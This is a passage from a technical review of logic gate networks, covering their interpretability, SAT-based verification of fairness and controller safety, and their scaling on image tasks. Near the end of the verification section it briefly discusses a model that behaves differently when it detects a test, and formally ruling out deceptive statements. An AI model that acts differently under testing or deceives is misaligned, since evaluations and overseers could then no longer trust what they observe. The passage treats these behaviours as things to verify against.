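Simplifying a circuit automatically won't necessarily reveal its structure either. In *The Game of Life Challenge*, an informal web page, a student asks how few AND, OR and NOT gates can compute Life's rule. The student gave the 512-row truth table to Espresso, an algorithm for simplifying logic, and got a circuit of 1,091 gates. After the student posted the problem online, someone designed an elegant circuit with 35 gates. The truth table doesn't explicitly show that the rule depends on the number of live neighbors, and the results of such algorithms depend heavily on how they group the table's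 rows.

The size of a learned circuit may reveal little about how simple its task is, since the learned circuit for Life used 336 gates for a rule that fits in 26. This casts doubt on the suggestion by Miotti and colleagues that learned circuits grow to match the complexity of their tasks. Their evidence is that the checkerboard used 22 active gates, a pattern of coloured stripes 465 and the outline of a lizard 577, but these are three runs of networks with different sizes and different amounts of memory per cell.

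Training can produce modules if the method builds the circuit piece by piece. The method in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) works in stages. Each stage selects some of the input bits, learns a small correction from them, and XORs it with the current prediction, which flips the prediction wherever the correction is 1. A program then translates the finished circuit into a neural network, so a reader can see which part of the network carries out which logical operation. The translation is exact, but whether the circuit learned the right rule for inputs missing from its training data depends on further assumptions. The stages are also unnamed, so a reader can see which predictions a stage flips without knowing what it represents.

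### From hundreds of gates to hundreds of thousands

Gate networks quickly become hard to explain as they grow, even when researchers try to make them easy to explain. In *eXpLogic*, Wormald, Koblah and colleagues (2025) reduced a network for handwritten digits to two layers of 2,500 gates, which still recognised 91.2% of them. Each output gate in a network this shallow depends on at most four pixels, so its complete truth table needs only 16 rows. But each digit has 250 output gates, and reading thousands of short truth tables doesn't make it obvious why the network classified an image as a 7.

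Wormald and colleagues therefore wrote a program that traces the connections backwards from an output and marks the pixels that influenced it, noting whether each pixel helped by being on or off. This produces a saliency map, a standard tool of post-hoc interpretability. Their maps were generally better than two common alternatives at predicting which changes to an image would change the answer, because the program could use the network's logical structure. The maps also showed which gates mattered for recognising one particular digit. Removing the others shrank the network by 87% and reduced performance by 3.8%. So the gates made the network easier to explain, but people still needed a tool to explain it. As Lipton pointed out about saliency maps in general, changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

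In Petersen and colleagues' six-layer digit network, each output gate can depend on up to 64 pixels, so its truth table could have 18 billion billion rows. The table below compares the circuits in this section with that network and with their largest network for colour photographs.

| Circuit | Gates | Time to read at one gate per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard rule, learned | 5 | 5 seconds |
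| Game of Life, designed by hand | 26 | 26 seconds |
| Game of Life, learned | 336 | 6 minutes |
| Digits, two layers | 5,000 | 1.4 hours |
| Digits, six layers | 384,000 | 4.4 days |
| Colour photographs | 61 million | almost 2 years |

All six circuits are equally discrete and sparse, since every gate has two inputs and one output. A person can follow the first four in an afternoon, but has a good chance of understanding only the first two as a whole.

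### Wentworth's argument about labels

Names, modules and reuse may not be equally important. According to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, names matter most, and people underestimate how much they contribute. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes as an example a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how much it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Most people find a diagram of this model easy to understand. Wentworth's argument, with one step that the essay leaves partly implicit, runs as follows:

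1. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world.
2. The sprinkler model looks interpretable because people have labelled its variables, but the mathematics doesn't use the labels. If someone replaced "rain" with a random string, the model would give the same answers. The same mathematics could also describe how exercise and room temperature affect a person's sleep.
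3. A model that learns its own variables gets no labels, or only labels that nobody has checked.
4. Working out what an unlabelled variable represents is the same problem for a node in a logical model as for a neuron, and we are no better at solving it for the node.

Learned logic is therefore no more interpretable than a neural network. Wentworth adds that labels can even do harm. People can at least see that they don't understand a neural network, but a node called "sprinkler" may convince them that they know what it represents.

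In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained DistilGPT2, a small transformer, to recognise emotions in tweets, then converted it into a circuit of yes-or-no conditions and rules. The circuit classifies the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, as sad. Seventy-three conditions hold for this tweet, and each adds votes for or against the possible emotions. The three strongest conditions supply only about a quarter of sadness's lead over joy.

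The strongest condition is that a certain attention unit selects a token in state sₐ. To find out what sₐ means here, Li and colleagues checked which token was in that state and found part of the emoji. That token entered the state through a rule with five conditions, which refer to three more unnamed states and an unnamed code. One of those states covers "cry", "miss" and fragments of "depression" and "anxiety". Although the rules are explicit, their meaning has to come from outside them. A reader might call this state "distress", but that label would be a guess from a handful of examples, as labels for neurons usually are.

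Wentworth's claim that the problem is the same for both kinds of model is less convincing for the Game of Life, where all nine inputs have known meanings. Someone who suspects that a gate detects "at least four live neighbours" can test all 512 cases and be certain. The same test works on a neuron in a small dense network, but a neuron's output can take many values, so the label would also have to explain those values. No truth table could confirm that a gate detects trees, however simple the gate, because nobody can define a tree in terms of pixels. Discrete logic therefore helps little with labels for things in the world, but it may help a lot with the steps from one label to the next.

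### Replies to Wentworth

Several readers accepted Wentworth's main point but thought the title too strong. One of them, in a review posted below the essay, writes that a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters would clearly be easier to interpret than a deep learning model that needed 5,000 for the same problem. A program with a trillion might still be easier in some technical sense than a model with a quadrillion, but nobody could read either. The reviewer suggests a more defensible claim, that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. Likewise, the six-layer digit network is about 59 times smaller than the dense network that matched its accuracy, but still far too large to read gate by gate.

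Another commenter thought that the learning is what makes deep learning hard to read. People can build a readable neural network by hand if they choose what each neuron means and set the weights to match. Logical models usually seem clearer because people write them by hand, and on this view they would lose that advantage if they had to learn their own variables. The two Life circuits fit this view well, since both use the same kinds of gates but only the one people designed is easy to understand.

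Others defended structure for its own sake. One commenter argued that because a large probabilistic model produces its answers by a known method of inference, it has less room for dangerous computation and leaves less for people to inspect. In the discussion that followed, someone said that if researchers found a neural network performing Bayesian inference on a huge table of probabilities, they would consider it great progress, even if they couldn't interpret the table. With a system built to work that way, they would know this from the start. But the commenter only partly accepted the argument, because a neural network and a probabilistic model without its inference method are both just circuits. The argument is even weaker for logic gate networks. We know what kind of operation each gate performs, but a large enough Boolean circuit can compute any function of its inputs, including harmful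 ones.

The discussion also touched on whether a readable model can be powerful. The writer Gwern proposed the maxim that "any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." A probabilistic programming researcher disagreed, citing the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and a simulator of global epidemics as counterexamples. Each is a large, useful model of some part of the world and is much easier to interpret than a neural network, even if no one person understands all of it.

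These examples show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. But many people wrote that software over years, naming its variables and dividing it into modules as they went. A sceptic in the thread conceded that simple models can be useful and doubted only that they would be enough for general intelligence. A program that learned everything from the colour of tires to strategies for solving mathematical problems might be a billion times more complicated than today's readable examples, and someone or something would have to name all its variables.

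### The LessWrong exchange of 2025

The same disagreement came up over logic gate networks in 2025, when Caleb Biddulph started a discussion of them on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI safety. Biddulph thought they could be much more interpretable than ordinary networks, and gave the five-gate checkerboard as an example. Given enough time, a person could in principle understand everything about how such a circuit works. Biddulph guessed that researchers could also work out roughly how an ordinary neural network makes a checkerboard, but that it would take much longer and leave some doubt about the "error terms" of the explanation.

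Post-hoc methods usually describe a network as a set of understandable parts plus an error term, which is the part of the network's activity that the explanation leaves out. The error term could contain something important. A complete list of a circuit's gates has no error term because it covers all of the computation, whether or not anyone understands the gates.

Gates also remove some of the ambiguity about what each unit does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny neural network that computes XOR. An exhaustive search found 59 candidate circuits in the network, and even a single one of these allowed several interpretations, which assigned different logic gates to the same neurons. Another search tested 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four of them fitted the network. Complete access to the weights didn't settle which description was right. In a gate network, each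 unit is a specific logic gate, such as AND, so its function doesn't need to be interpreted. Ambiguity can return when a reader interprets a group of gates as, say, a counter.

The main objection in the LessWrong discussion was about size. One participant argued that gate networks aren't substantially more interpretable than neural networks, because both have millions of units and people have to study them at a higher level of abstraction. This seems right for the networks that perform well on images. A reader who knows exactly what each of 61 million gates computes still doesn't know which ones to look at. Having no error term is still somewhat useful at that size, mainly for computer programs that can check every gate.

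The reply to Wentworth's essay in the discussion was that interpretability needs both accurate labels, such as "this detects trees", and an understanding of how the labelled parts affect each other. Knowing the connections is nearly useless without labels, but having both is much better than labels alone, and sparse, exact connections are easier to understand.

This led to a proposal to combine gate networks with something like a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity of the first as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. In a gate network, this method might find groups of gates that act together and suggest what they represent. However, the autoencoder is itself learned and fits imperfectly, so the labels would be approximate even though the gates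 are exact. Researchers could still test some labels exactly, because a program can trace which gates a labelled group depends on.

Biddulph also suggested training gate networks to reuse groups of gates, much as an 8-bit adder is built from 1-bit adders. This would address the objection from size more directly, since a reader would have to understand each group only once. The convolutional networks of Petersen and colleagues already reuse their gate trees across an image, but the designers imposed this reuse rather than training the networks to develop it.

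## Proving what a logic circuit does

A person can learn how a circuit behaves on untried inputs by reading its gates, but a computer can sometimes prove how it behaves without anyone reading them. Given a claim about the circuit, a program either proves the claim for every input or finds an input for which it is false. This can work on circuits too large for a person to follow, because the program needs only the exact list of gates, not an explanation of what each gate is for.

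### From gates to clauses

Many of these proofs use the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be 0 or 1. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", as in "A or not B". A SAT solver is a program that determines whether some choice of 0s and 1s makes every clause true.

To turn a circuit into a SAT problem, we give each wire a variable and write a few clauses for each gate that rule out combinations of values that contradict its truth table. Take the half adder again, with inputs A and B, sum digit S = A XOR B and carry C = A AND B. Two binary digits can't add up to 3, so S and C should never both be 1. To prove this, we add the opposite claim, that both are 1, and run the solver to look for a solution.

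| Part of the problem | Clauses |
|---|---|
| C = A AND B | (A or not C), (B or not C), (C or not A or not B) |
| S = A XOR B | (A or B or not S), (not A or not B or not S), (S or not A or B), (S or A or not B) |
| Opposite of the claim | (S), (C) |

The last row makes C equal to 1. "A or not C" then forces A to be 1, and "B or not C" does the same for B. But S is also 1, so "not A or not B or not S" is false. Every step was forced, so the nine clauses have no solution, and the claim holds for all inputs.

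Suppose training had chosen OR instead of XOR for the sum. The clauses for S would then be (A or B or not S), (S or not A) and (S or not B), and setting all four variables to 1 would satisfy every clause. The solver would return this assignment as a counterexample, and running the faulty circuit once on inputs 1 and 1 would confirm that it outputs 3.

In bigger problems, the forced steps run out. The solver then guesses a value for a variable, works out what follows, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. This is the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland procedure, the subject of *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (2026). Modern solvers also add a new clause after each contradiction to avoid reaching the same one again.

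A solver can also compare two circuits. We feed both the same inputs, join their outputs with an XOR gate, and ask the solver for an input that makes the XOR 1. If there is none, the circuits are equivalent. For the two Game of Life circuits, trying all 512 inputs is easier, but the method also applies to circuits with hundreds of inputs. A solver can still fail on large comparisons. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), the baseline solver solved one of four validation problems and a specialised one solved three. The specialised solver ran the circuits on many inputs at once, looked for pairs of wires whose values were always equal or opposite on those inputs, and then tested those pairs.

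### Fairness proofs for small gate networks

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), Kresse, Yu and colleagues applied SAT solving to networks trained on tables of personal data, including the Adult income and ProPublica COMPAS datasets. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates.

The fairness claim concerns pairs of people whose records differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity. If the network makes a prediction for one of them with confidence above some threshold, it must make the same prediction for the other. Confidence here means the winning class's share of all the ones in the output layer. The formula contains two copies of the network, one per person, a sorting circuit that compares the numbers of ones, and clauses that rule out impossible records. Kresse and colleagues repeated the solver query with different thresholds to search for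 the lowest one at which no unfair pair exists.

Each query took under 10 seconds for a COMPAS network with 900 gates and a German Credit network with 150. In the full fairness experiment, every network passed within the eight-hour limit except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, nearly all of which ran out of time. Circuit size alone doesn't explain the timeouts, since 900-gate networks for the other datasets finished. German Credit has 16 features per person, while the other datasets have seven to nine.

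On the Adult data, enlarging the output layer slowed the solver considerably, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect. More output gates mean more ones to count and more possible levels of confidence. Image networks may therefore be harder to verify, since the largest two-class networks here had 150 output gates per class, whereas Petersen and colleagues' digit network has 6,400.

Such a proof can also be empty, meaning that the claim is true only because no input ever reaches the confidence threshold. Kresse and colleagues checked for this and found some examples in their robustness tests, where the numerical features of two records may differ slightly. When they allowed differences of four or five steps on the Adult data, no input reached the threshold that the search had returned.

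Even when the fairness claim isn't empty, it is narrow, because a network that ignored ethnicity but relied on features correlated with it would pass at every threshold.

### Controllers that act repeatedly

A network that steers a car makes a series of decisions, and the one that causes a crash may come well before it, when the car is already going too fast to stop. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) verify and repair such controllers, built as networks of lookup tables that have an exact circuit form. According to *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025), these networks can match ordinary ones even on difficult simulated tasks.

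The controller receives only coarse measurements, so the possible states fall into a finite number of boxes, and it takes the same action throughout each box. The verifier starts with every permitted initial state and computes a region certain to contain all the states the system could reach by the next decision. It then repeats the computation from that region. If the region never touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for as many steps as the verifier has covered. If the region also stops growing, the controller is safe indefinitely.

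When the check fails, a procedure called ReachECO looks for a different action that would avoid the danger. If no action at that step would work, it tries the step before, and so on backwards. It then patches the circuit for the affected boxes and leaves the controller's behaviour elsewhere unchanged, whereas retraining can change it anywhere. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers on three simulated benchmarks, including cruise control and docking.

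A controller can fail the check and still be safe, because the computed region is usually larger than the set of states the system can reach. A successful check depends on the equations that describe the car or spacecraft, so it doesn't cover icy roads if those equations leave out ice.

### Verifying ordinary networks

Researchers also verify ordinary networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A typical problem is to determine whether tiny changes to one particular image can change the label the network gives it. The program computes upper and lower bounds on what each unit can output over a range of inputs, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The largest network in the competition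 had 138 million parameters.

One set of image-classification problems used much smaller vision transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

Kresse and colleagues left out a comparison of their solving times with those for ordinary networks because they couldn't reproduce the times an earlier group had published. Another group tried to verify ordinary networks of similar accuracy on two of the same datasets, and every run either found a counterexample or timed out. But that group was testing a stricter claim, which had to hold even when the network was unsure. So there is no good evidence yet that gate networks are faster to verify than dense networks of equal accuracy.

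Gate networks have a clear advantage in exactness. Verifiers for ordinary networks often assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the computers that run the networks round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that whether an input very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on numerical details of how the network runs. A gate outputs the same bit on every machine. SAT solvers can also write out a proof for a separate program to check, and the competition's organisers hope to require such proofs from entrants one day. This year, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

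Some researchers use solvers on parts of larger transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a task circuit for matching quotation marks in a transformer about the size of GPT-2. The solver verified the circuit's equivalence on all 1,280 prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that the outputs of a network and a candidate task circuit stay close for every input in a small neighbourhood. Both results are exact, but they cover only the prompts or neighbourhoods that the researchers picked.

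### How hard the problem can get

SAT is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody has found an algorithm that solves every SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, so a negative answer is the one that is quick to check. One input on which the circuits differ disproves equivalence, but a proof that no such input exists may be enormous.

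Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked whether some kinds of model are easier to explain in this sense. They studied questions about single predictions, such as the smallest number of input bits one must flip to change the answer. They also studied "sufficient reasons", which are sets of input bits that guarantee the answer whatever the other bits are. They compared dense networks, single weighted sums and decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions with no question repeated on any path.

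| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k flipped bits change the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are these bits a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k bits? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing bits give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

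"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a problem practical to solve. The other entries are classes of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

Boolean circuits, like dense networks, are hard to analyse in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues show that a dense network can imitate any circuit, since a ReLU unit can compute NOT as relu(1 − x) and AND as relu(x + y − 1). For a circuit that outputs 0 on some input, deciding whether flipping some set of input bits would make it output 1 is SAT. Replacing weights with gates therefore doesn't make the worst case easier. Decision diagrams are easier to analyse because their structure is restricted in ways that a gate network's is not.

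These results concern the hardest examples of each kind, which training may never produce. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the ranking of models depends on the question. Weighted sums do better than decision diagrams in the third row of the table and worse in the fourth. The experiments don't show what to expect in practice either, since one 900-gate network took seconds per query and most 450-gate networks for German Credit took more than eight hours.

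Even a successful proof may explain nothing. A SAT solver's proof for Schur Number Five, a problem about colouring whole numbers, takes up about two petabytes. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) noted that there was no paper. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after its release, but *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that it still lacked a complete human explanation.

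### Stating the claim

A solver can prove a property only if someone has written it as a condition on bits. Robustness to small pixel changes is easy to write as the condition that every image differing from a given image in at most k bits must get the same label. Another such condition is monotonicity, the rule that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Regulators require it in credit scoring and insurance pricing. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that monotonicity is exactly as hard to check as robustness for an arbitrary trained network.

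Language is more difficult. SafeNLP, a set of problems in the 2026 verification competition, is based partly on a European law requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when asked. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 128 hidden units uses 30 numbers to classify whether the sentence is such a question. For each question in the data, the designers generated many rewordings and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around their vectors. The verifier tries to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

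The proof is about the box, which only roughly represents the meaning of the question. The box may leave out a rewording that nobody generated or include a sentence that means something else. The proof also covers only the small network that recognises the question, so the chatbot could still give a false answer.

We can't even draw a box for "does not deceive", because whether a statement deceives depends on whether it is true and on what the reader will conclude from it, and neither is an input bit. A definition might use the model's internal wires instead. If one wire meant "this statement is false", a solver could search for inputs where that wire is 1 and the model makes the statement anyway. If no such inputs existed, the solver could prove that the model never makes the statement when the wire is 1. It couldn't prove that the wire means what its label says, which is Wentworth's problem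 with labels again.

Narrower claims may be more useful. Developers want a model to behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This claim has the same form as the fairness claim, with "this is a test" in place of ethnicity. If a controller had an input bit for test mode, a solver could search for cases where flipping the bit changes the controller's action. But a language model has no single bit to flip, because it can pick up hints of a test from any part of a long prompt.

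## How far logic gate networks scale

The gate networks that people have read or verified have at most a few thousand gates and do simple jobs. Even Petersen and colleagues' network of 61 million gates only sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. A readable network that took over part of a language model's work would have to be far more capable, but larger gate networks train slowly, lose accuracy when rounded, and often gain nothing from extra layers or width.

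### Cheaper training

During training, a standard unit stores 16 scores and computes 16 formulas, although the finished gate needs only 4 bits. Rüttgers and colleagues replace the scores with four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the gate's truth table. If the inputs are 1 with probabilities a and b, the unit's output is the average of the four numbers, weighted by the probability of each row:

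h = (1 − a)(1 − b)ω₀₀ + (1 − a)bω₀₁ + a(1 − b)ω₁₀ + abω₁₁

After training, every number above 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0. This removes one of the rounding errors described earlier, in which a unit that behaved most like OR became "A". In the new version, a unit's parameters are its outputs for the four input pairs, so rounding them always gives the gate closest to what the unit computes.

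The change makes the model four times smaller during training. It also sped up learning in an 80-layer network for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The old version reached its best accuracy after 222,000 training steps, and the new one passed that level after 26,000, 8.5 times fewer. This is a single comparison on a very deep network, and the old version trains especially badly at that depth, so shallower networks may gain less. Each step was also faster when the program processed one image at a time, but this advantage shrinks with the large batches people normally use.

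*LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) keeps the 16 scores but avoids computing the 16 formulas separately. Every formula is a combination of the same four terms, 1, a, b and ab, so a program can add up the coefficients first and then compute one formula. For the unit in the earlier example, with 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR, that formula is 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.3ab, which gives 0.564 for inputs of 0.8 and 0.6, as before. With this shortcut, a network with three layers of 32,000 gates trained in 8 minutes instead of 32.

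Neither method changes the kind of circuit that training produces, so more efficient training doesn't make a network easier to read, but it does let researchers try more designs.

### Rounding and idle gates

A common way to shrink the discretization gap is to train with a straight-through estimator. The program computes each unit's output with its most probable gate, as the finished circuit will, but calculates the slopes as if the unit were still a mixture of all 16 gates. The slopes are slightly wrong because they belong to a different function, but the loss now measures the real circuit's performance. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) also adds random noise to the scores. Fojcik and colleagues report that this method made training more stable and left fewer gates unused.

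Gerlach proved that rounding can fail even when every unit is nearly certain, and also tested whether a program could choose gates by their effect on the final loss. The estimated effect of each gate is the slope of the loss multiplied by the change in the unit's output. In the worked example, the loss is h²/2, where h is the unit's output, and the slope is 0.564. Keeping only AND lowers the output by 0.084, so the predicted change in the loss is −0.047, close to the true change of −0.044. The estimate is less reliable for larger changes in output. For the gate that always gives 0, the predicted change in the loss is −0.318, but the true change is −0.159.

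Gerlach found the same pattern in trained networks. The estimates were accurate for each unit's most probable gate, but the gates with the most favorable estimates were often far from the unit's current output, and some raised the loss substantially. Gerlach therefore used the estimates only to decide when to fix a unit to its most probable gate during training. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 66.3% accuracy this way, compared with 64.6% when every unit was rounded at the end of training. Fixing all the gates at once, two-thirds of the way through training, gave 66.4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having real gates in the network before training ends, regardless of the order in which units are fixed.

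Some units learn a gate that does nothing useful. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* reports that gates that always output 0 or always output 1 were the most common type in every layer of its networks but the last. Such a gate blocks all information from its inputs, and the losses add up over many layers. Removing the two constant functions from the available gates, except in the last layer, prevented a drop in accuracy in networks with more than four layers and shrank the discretization gap. Useless gates are less of a problem for someone reading the finished circuit, since a program can delete them.

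### Why extra layers stop helping

Depth is valuable in theory because some functions need exponentially more gates if a circuit has too few layers. However, deep gate networks have often been less accurate than shallow ones.

One cause is that the error signal fades. Rüttgers and colleagues found that it shrank to about 10⁻³⁴ in a 40-layer network. Using their four-number units alone raised it only to 10⁻¹⁶. The signal stays much stronger if every gate also starts as a near copy of its first input, as in Petersen and colleagues' 2024 networks.

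An, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* that a strong training signal isn't enough for these networks to scale with depth. They trained randomly wired networks with near-copy starts and straight-through estimators. Updates stayed large in nearly every layer, but accuracy still fell as they added layers.

They attribute the problem to the wiring. Each early gate soon feeds nearly every output gate, and each output gate sends back its own correction. If one correction would raise a score by 1 and another would lower it by 0.9, the score rises by only 0.1, and most of the information in both corrections is lost. In a 100-layer network at the start of training, many early gates received no usable correction from any output. Giving each class its own set of gates restored the corrections, but they still partly cancelled each other.

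An and colleagues solve this by dividing the network into separate chains. Gate i in each layer takes one input from gate i in the previous layer and the other directly from the image. Each chain ends in one output gate, so its gates receive corrections only from that output. For the image input, training picks one bit from 32 random candidates. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 12,000 gates per layer.

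| Layers | Gates | Random wiring | Separate chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48,000 | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 120,000 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 600,000 | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 1.2 million | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| 150 | 1.8 million | 47.9% | 56.5% |

An and colleagues' own version of Rüttgers and colleagues' network did even worse in these tests, falling to 22.7% at 150 layers. Rüttgers and colleagues had found no such collapse at 80 layers, but they had also trained their network on altered copies of the images, which An and colleagues did not use.

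Depth now helps, but only slightly. Going from 4 layers to 150 adds 2.9 percentage points and takes 37 times as many gates. A network of the same design with four layers of 128,000 gates (512,000 in total) reached 57.3%, so adding width used gates much more efficiently than adding depth. An and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage for every fixed number of gates.

The chains may be more interesting for readability than for accuracy. In a trained 100-layer network, 88.4% of the gates only copied the value before them in the chain, and 11.4% combined it with a bit of the image. An average chain therefore has about 11 gates that use the image. An AND gate sets the chain's value to 0 if the image bit is 0 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, while an OR gate sets it to 1 if the bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A person can easily follow 11 such steps. But thousands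 of chains vote on every image, and no chain can use a result from another, so a network like this couldn't contain a shared module such as the counter in the hand-designed Game of Life circuit.

### Learning the wires

Random wiring also wastes gates, because many of them combine largely unrelated bits. A network can learn its wiring the same way it learns its gates. Each gate input has several candidate sources, each with a score. During training, the input is a weighted average of the candidates, and afterwards only the highest-scoring one is kept.

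With this method, *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* reports 98.45% accuracy on handwritten digits from a single layer of 8,000 gates. Petersen and colleagues' randomly wired network reached 98.47% with 48 times as many gates (384,000). A single layer of 8,000 randomly wired gates got only 91.2%.

Fojcik and colleagues independently reached 98.45% with 8,000 gates, and 98.95% with two layers of 16,000. They trained on ten slightly rotated or stretched copies of the images, which Petersen and colleagues did not, so some of the improvement comes from the extra data. But in their comparison, randomly wired networks trained on the same images consistently did worst.

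The single layer of 8,000 gates is simple enough to describe completely. Each gate tests a condition on two pixels, such as "this pixel is light and that one is dark". Each digit has 800 of these conditions, and the network predicts the digit with the most true ones. Reading them all at one gate per second would take a little over two hours, compared with 4.4 days for the network of 384,000 gates. The reader would know exactly what every gate means, which is rare for a learned model this accurate, but would still learn little from 800 conditions on pairs of pixels about what makes a 7 look like a 7.

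Learning the wires makes training dense again, because each gate input needs a score for every candidate wire. If all 784 pixels are candidates for each of the 16,000 gate inputs, the first layer has 12.5 million wire scores, and a second layer of 8,000 gates would add 128 million. Limiting the candidates removes most of these scores. Fojcik and colleagues' best digit network had 32 random candidates for each wire.

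Adding layers can reduce accuracy here too. With all possible wires as candidates and the usual learning rate, accuracy on the digits fell from 98% with one layer to 15% with six. Raising the learning rate, using straight-through estimators and removing constant gates kept accuracy stable up to ten layers, but most of the improvement came from the first two.

The savings in gates are also smaller on harder images: fivefold on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly fiftyfold on the digits. Fojcik and colleagues reached 61.0% on CIFAR-10 with 256,000 gates, again with extra training images. Petersen and colleagues' randomly wired network had reached 60.8% with 1.28 million gates.

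### More classes and wider networks

Logic gate networks choose the class whose output gates produce the most ones, so each class needs its own group of output gates. Researchers had suspected this would fail with many classes. With 64,000 output gates, each class gets 6,400 if there are ten classes but only 32 if there are 2,000.

Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *From MNIST to ImageNet* that training depends heavily on the constant that divides each class's total before the softmax. Suppose the constant is 100 and each class has 32 gates. After the division, one class can lead another by at most 0.32, so a class with all its gates on is only 1.4 times as probable as a class with none on. The network can't give any class a high probability, so it learns badly. A smaller constant solves this, but it can make training unstable when each class has many gates. With 6,400 gates per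 class, a constant of 1 would turn a lead of 100 gates into near certainty.

Brändle and colleagues made an easy task to test the output layer on its own. Each class fixes between 5 and 40 of 784 bits, and the other bits are random. With a suitable constant, a gate network with 256,000 gates per layer beat a dense network with three layers of 512 units on up to 300 classes. It was still ahead with 2,000 classes, and 32 gates per class were enough.

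Real photographs were harder. On ImageNet-32, which has up to 1,000 classes of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the gate network came close to the dense one for up to 100 classes but fell behind with more. Doubling the gates per layer to 512,000 hardly helped, probably because each output gate in a six-layer network can depend on at most 64 of an image's 9,216 bits. That is 0.7% of the input, compared with about 8% in the invented task. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the limited information that reaches the output gates, not the counting.

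Convolutional gate networks cover more of the image, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy levelled off as they added gate trees to each layer. For every pair of trees, they then counted the truth-table rows in which gates at matching positions differ. OR and XOR differ in one row, for example, while AND and XOR differ in three. The average distance by this count fell from 3.05 with 128 trees to 1.86 with 512, so the added trees were increasingly alike. However, the measure ignores which input bits each tree uses, and two trees with the same gates can still detect different things.

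Park and colleagues address this by dividing the trees into groups and adding a small router, also made of gates, that picks one group for each image. They found most of the repetition in the first gates of each tree, so their final version switches only those gates and shares the rest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.3%. A router with random, untrained gates reached 69.4%, so almost half of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the groups well. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose from 10.6% to 13.4%. Even with the router, adding layers didn't help.

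### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Brändle and colleagues gave all their networks the same coarse bits, which makes the comparison fairly even. The table shows the best result from the standard gate network design across several values of the dividing constant, and the best result they report for dense networks with these bits. Changes to the output layer or its training raised some of the gate networks' scores slightly, to 55.6% on CIFAR-10 and 24.4% on CIFAR-100. The test with 67 classes combines handwritten letters and digits, Japanese characters, and pictures of clothes.

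| Test | Dense network | Gate network | Convolutional gate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 67 combined classes | 83.5% | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.8% | 22.9% | 31.0% |

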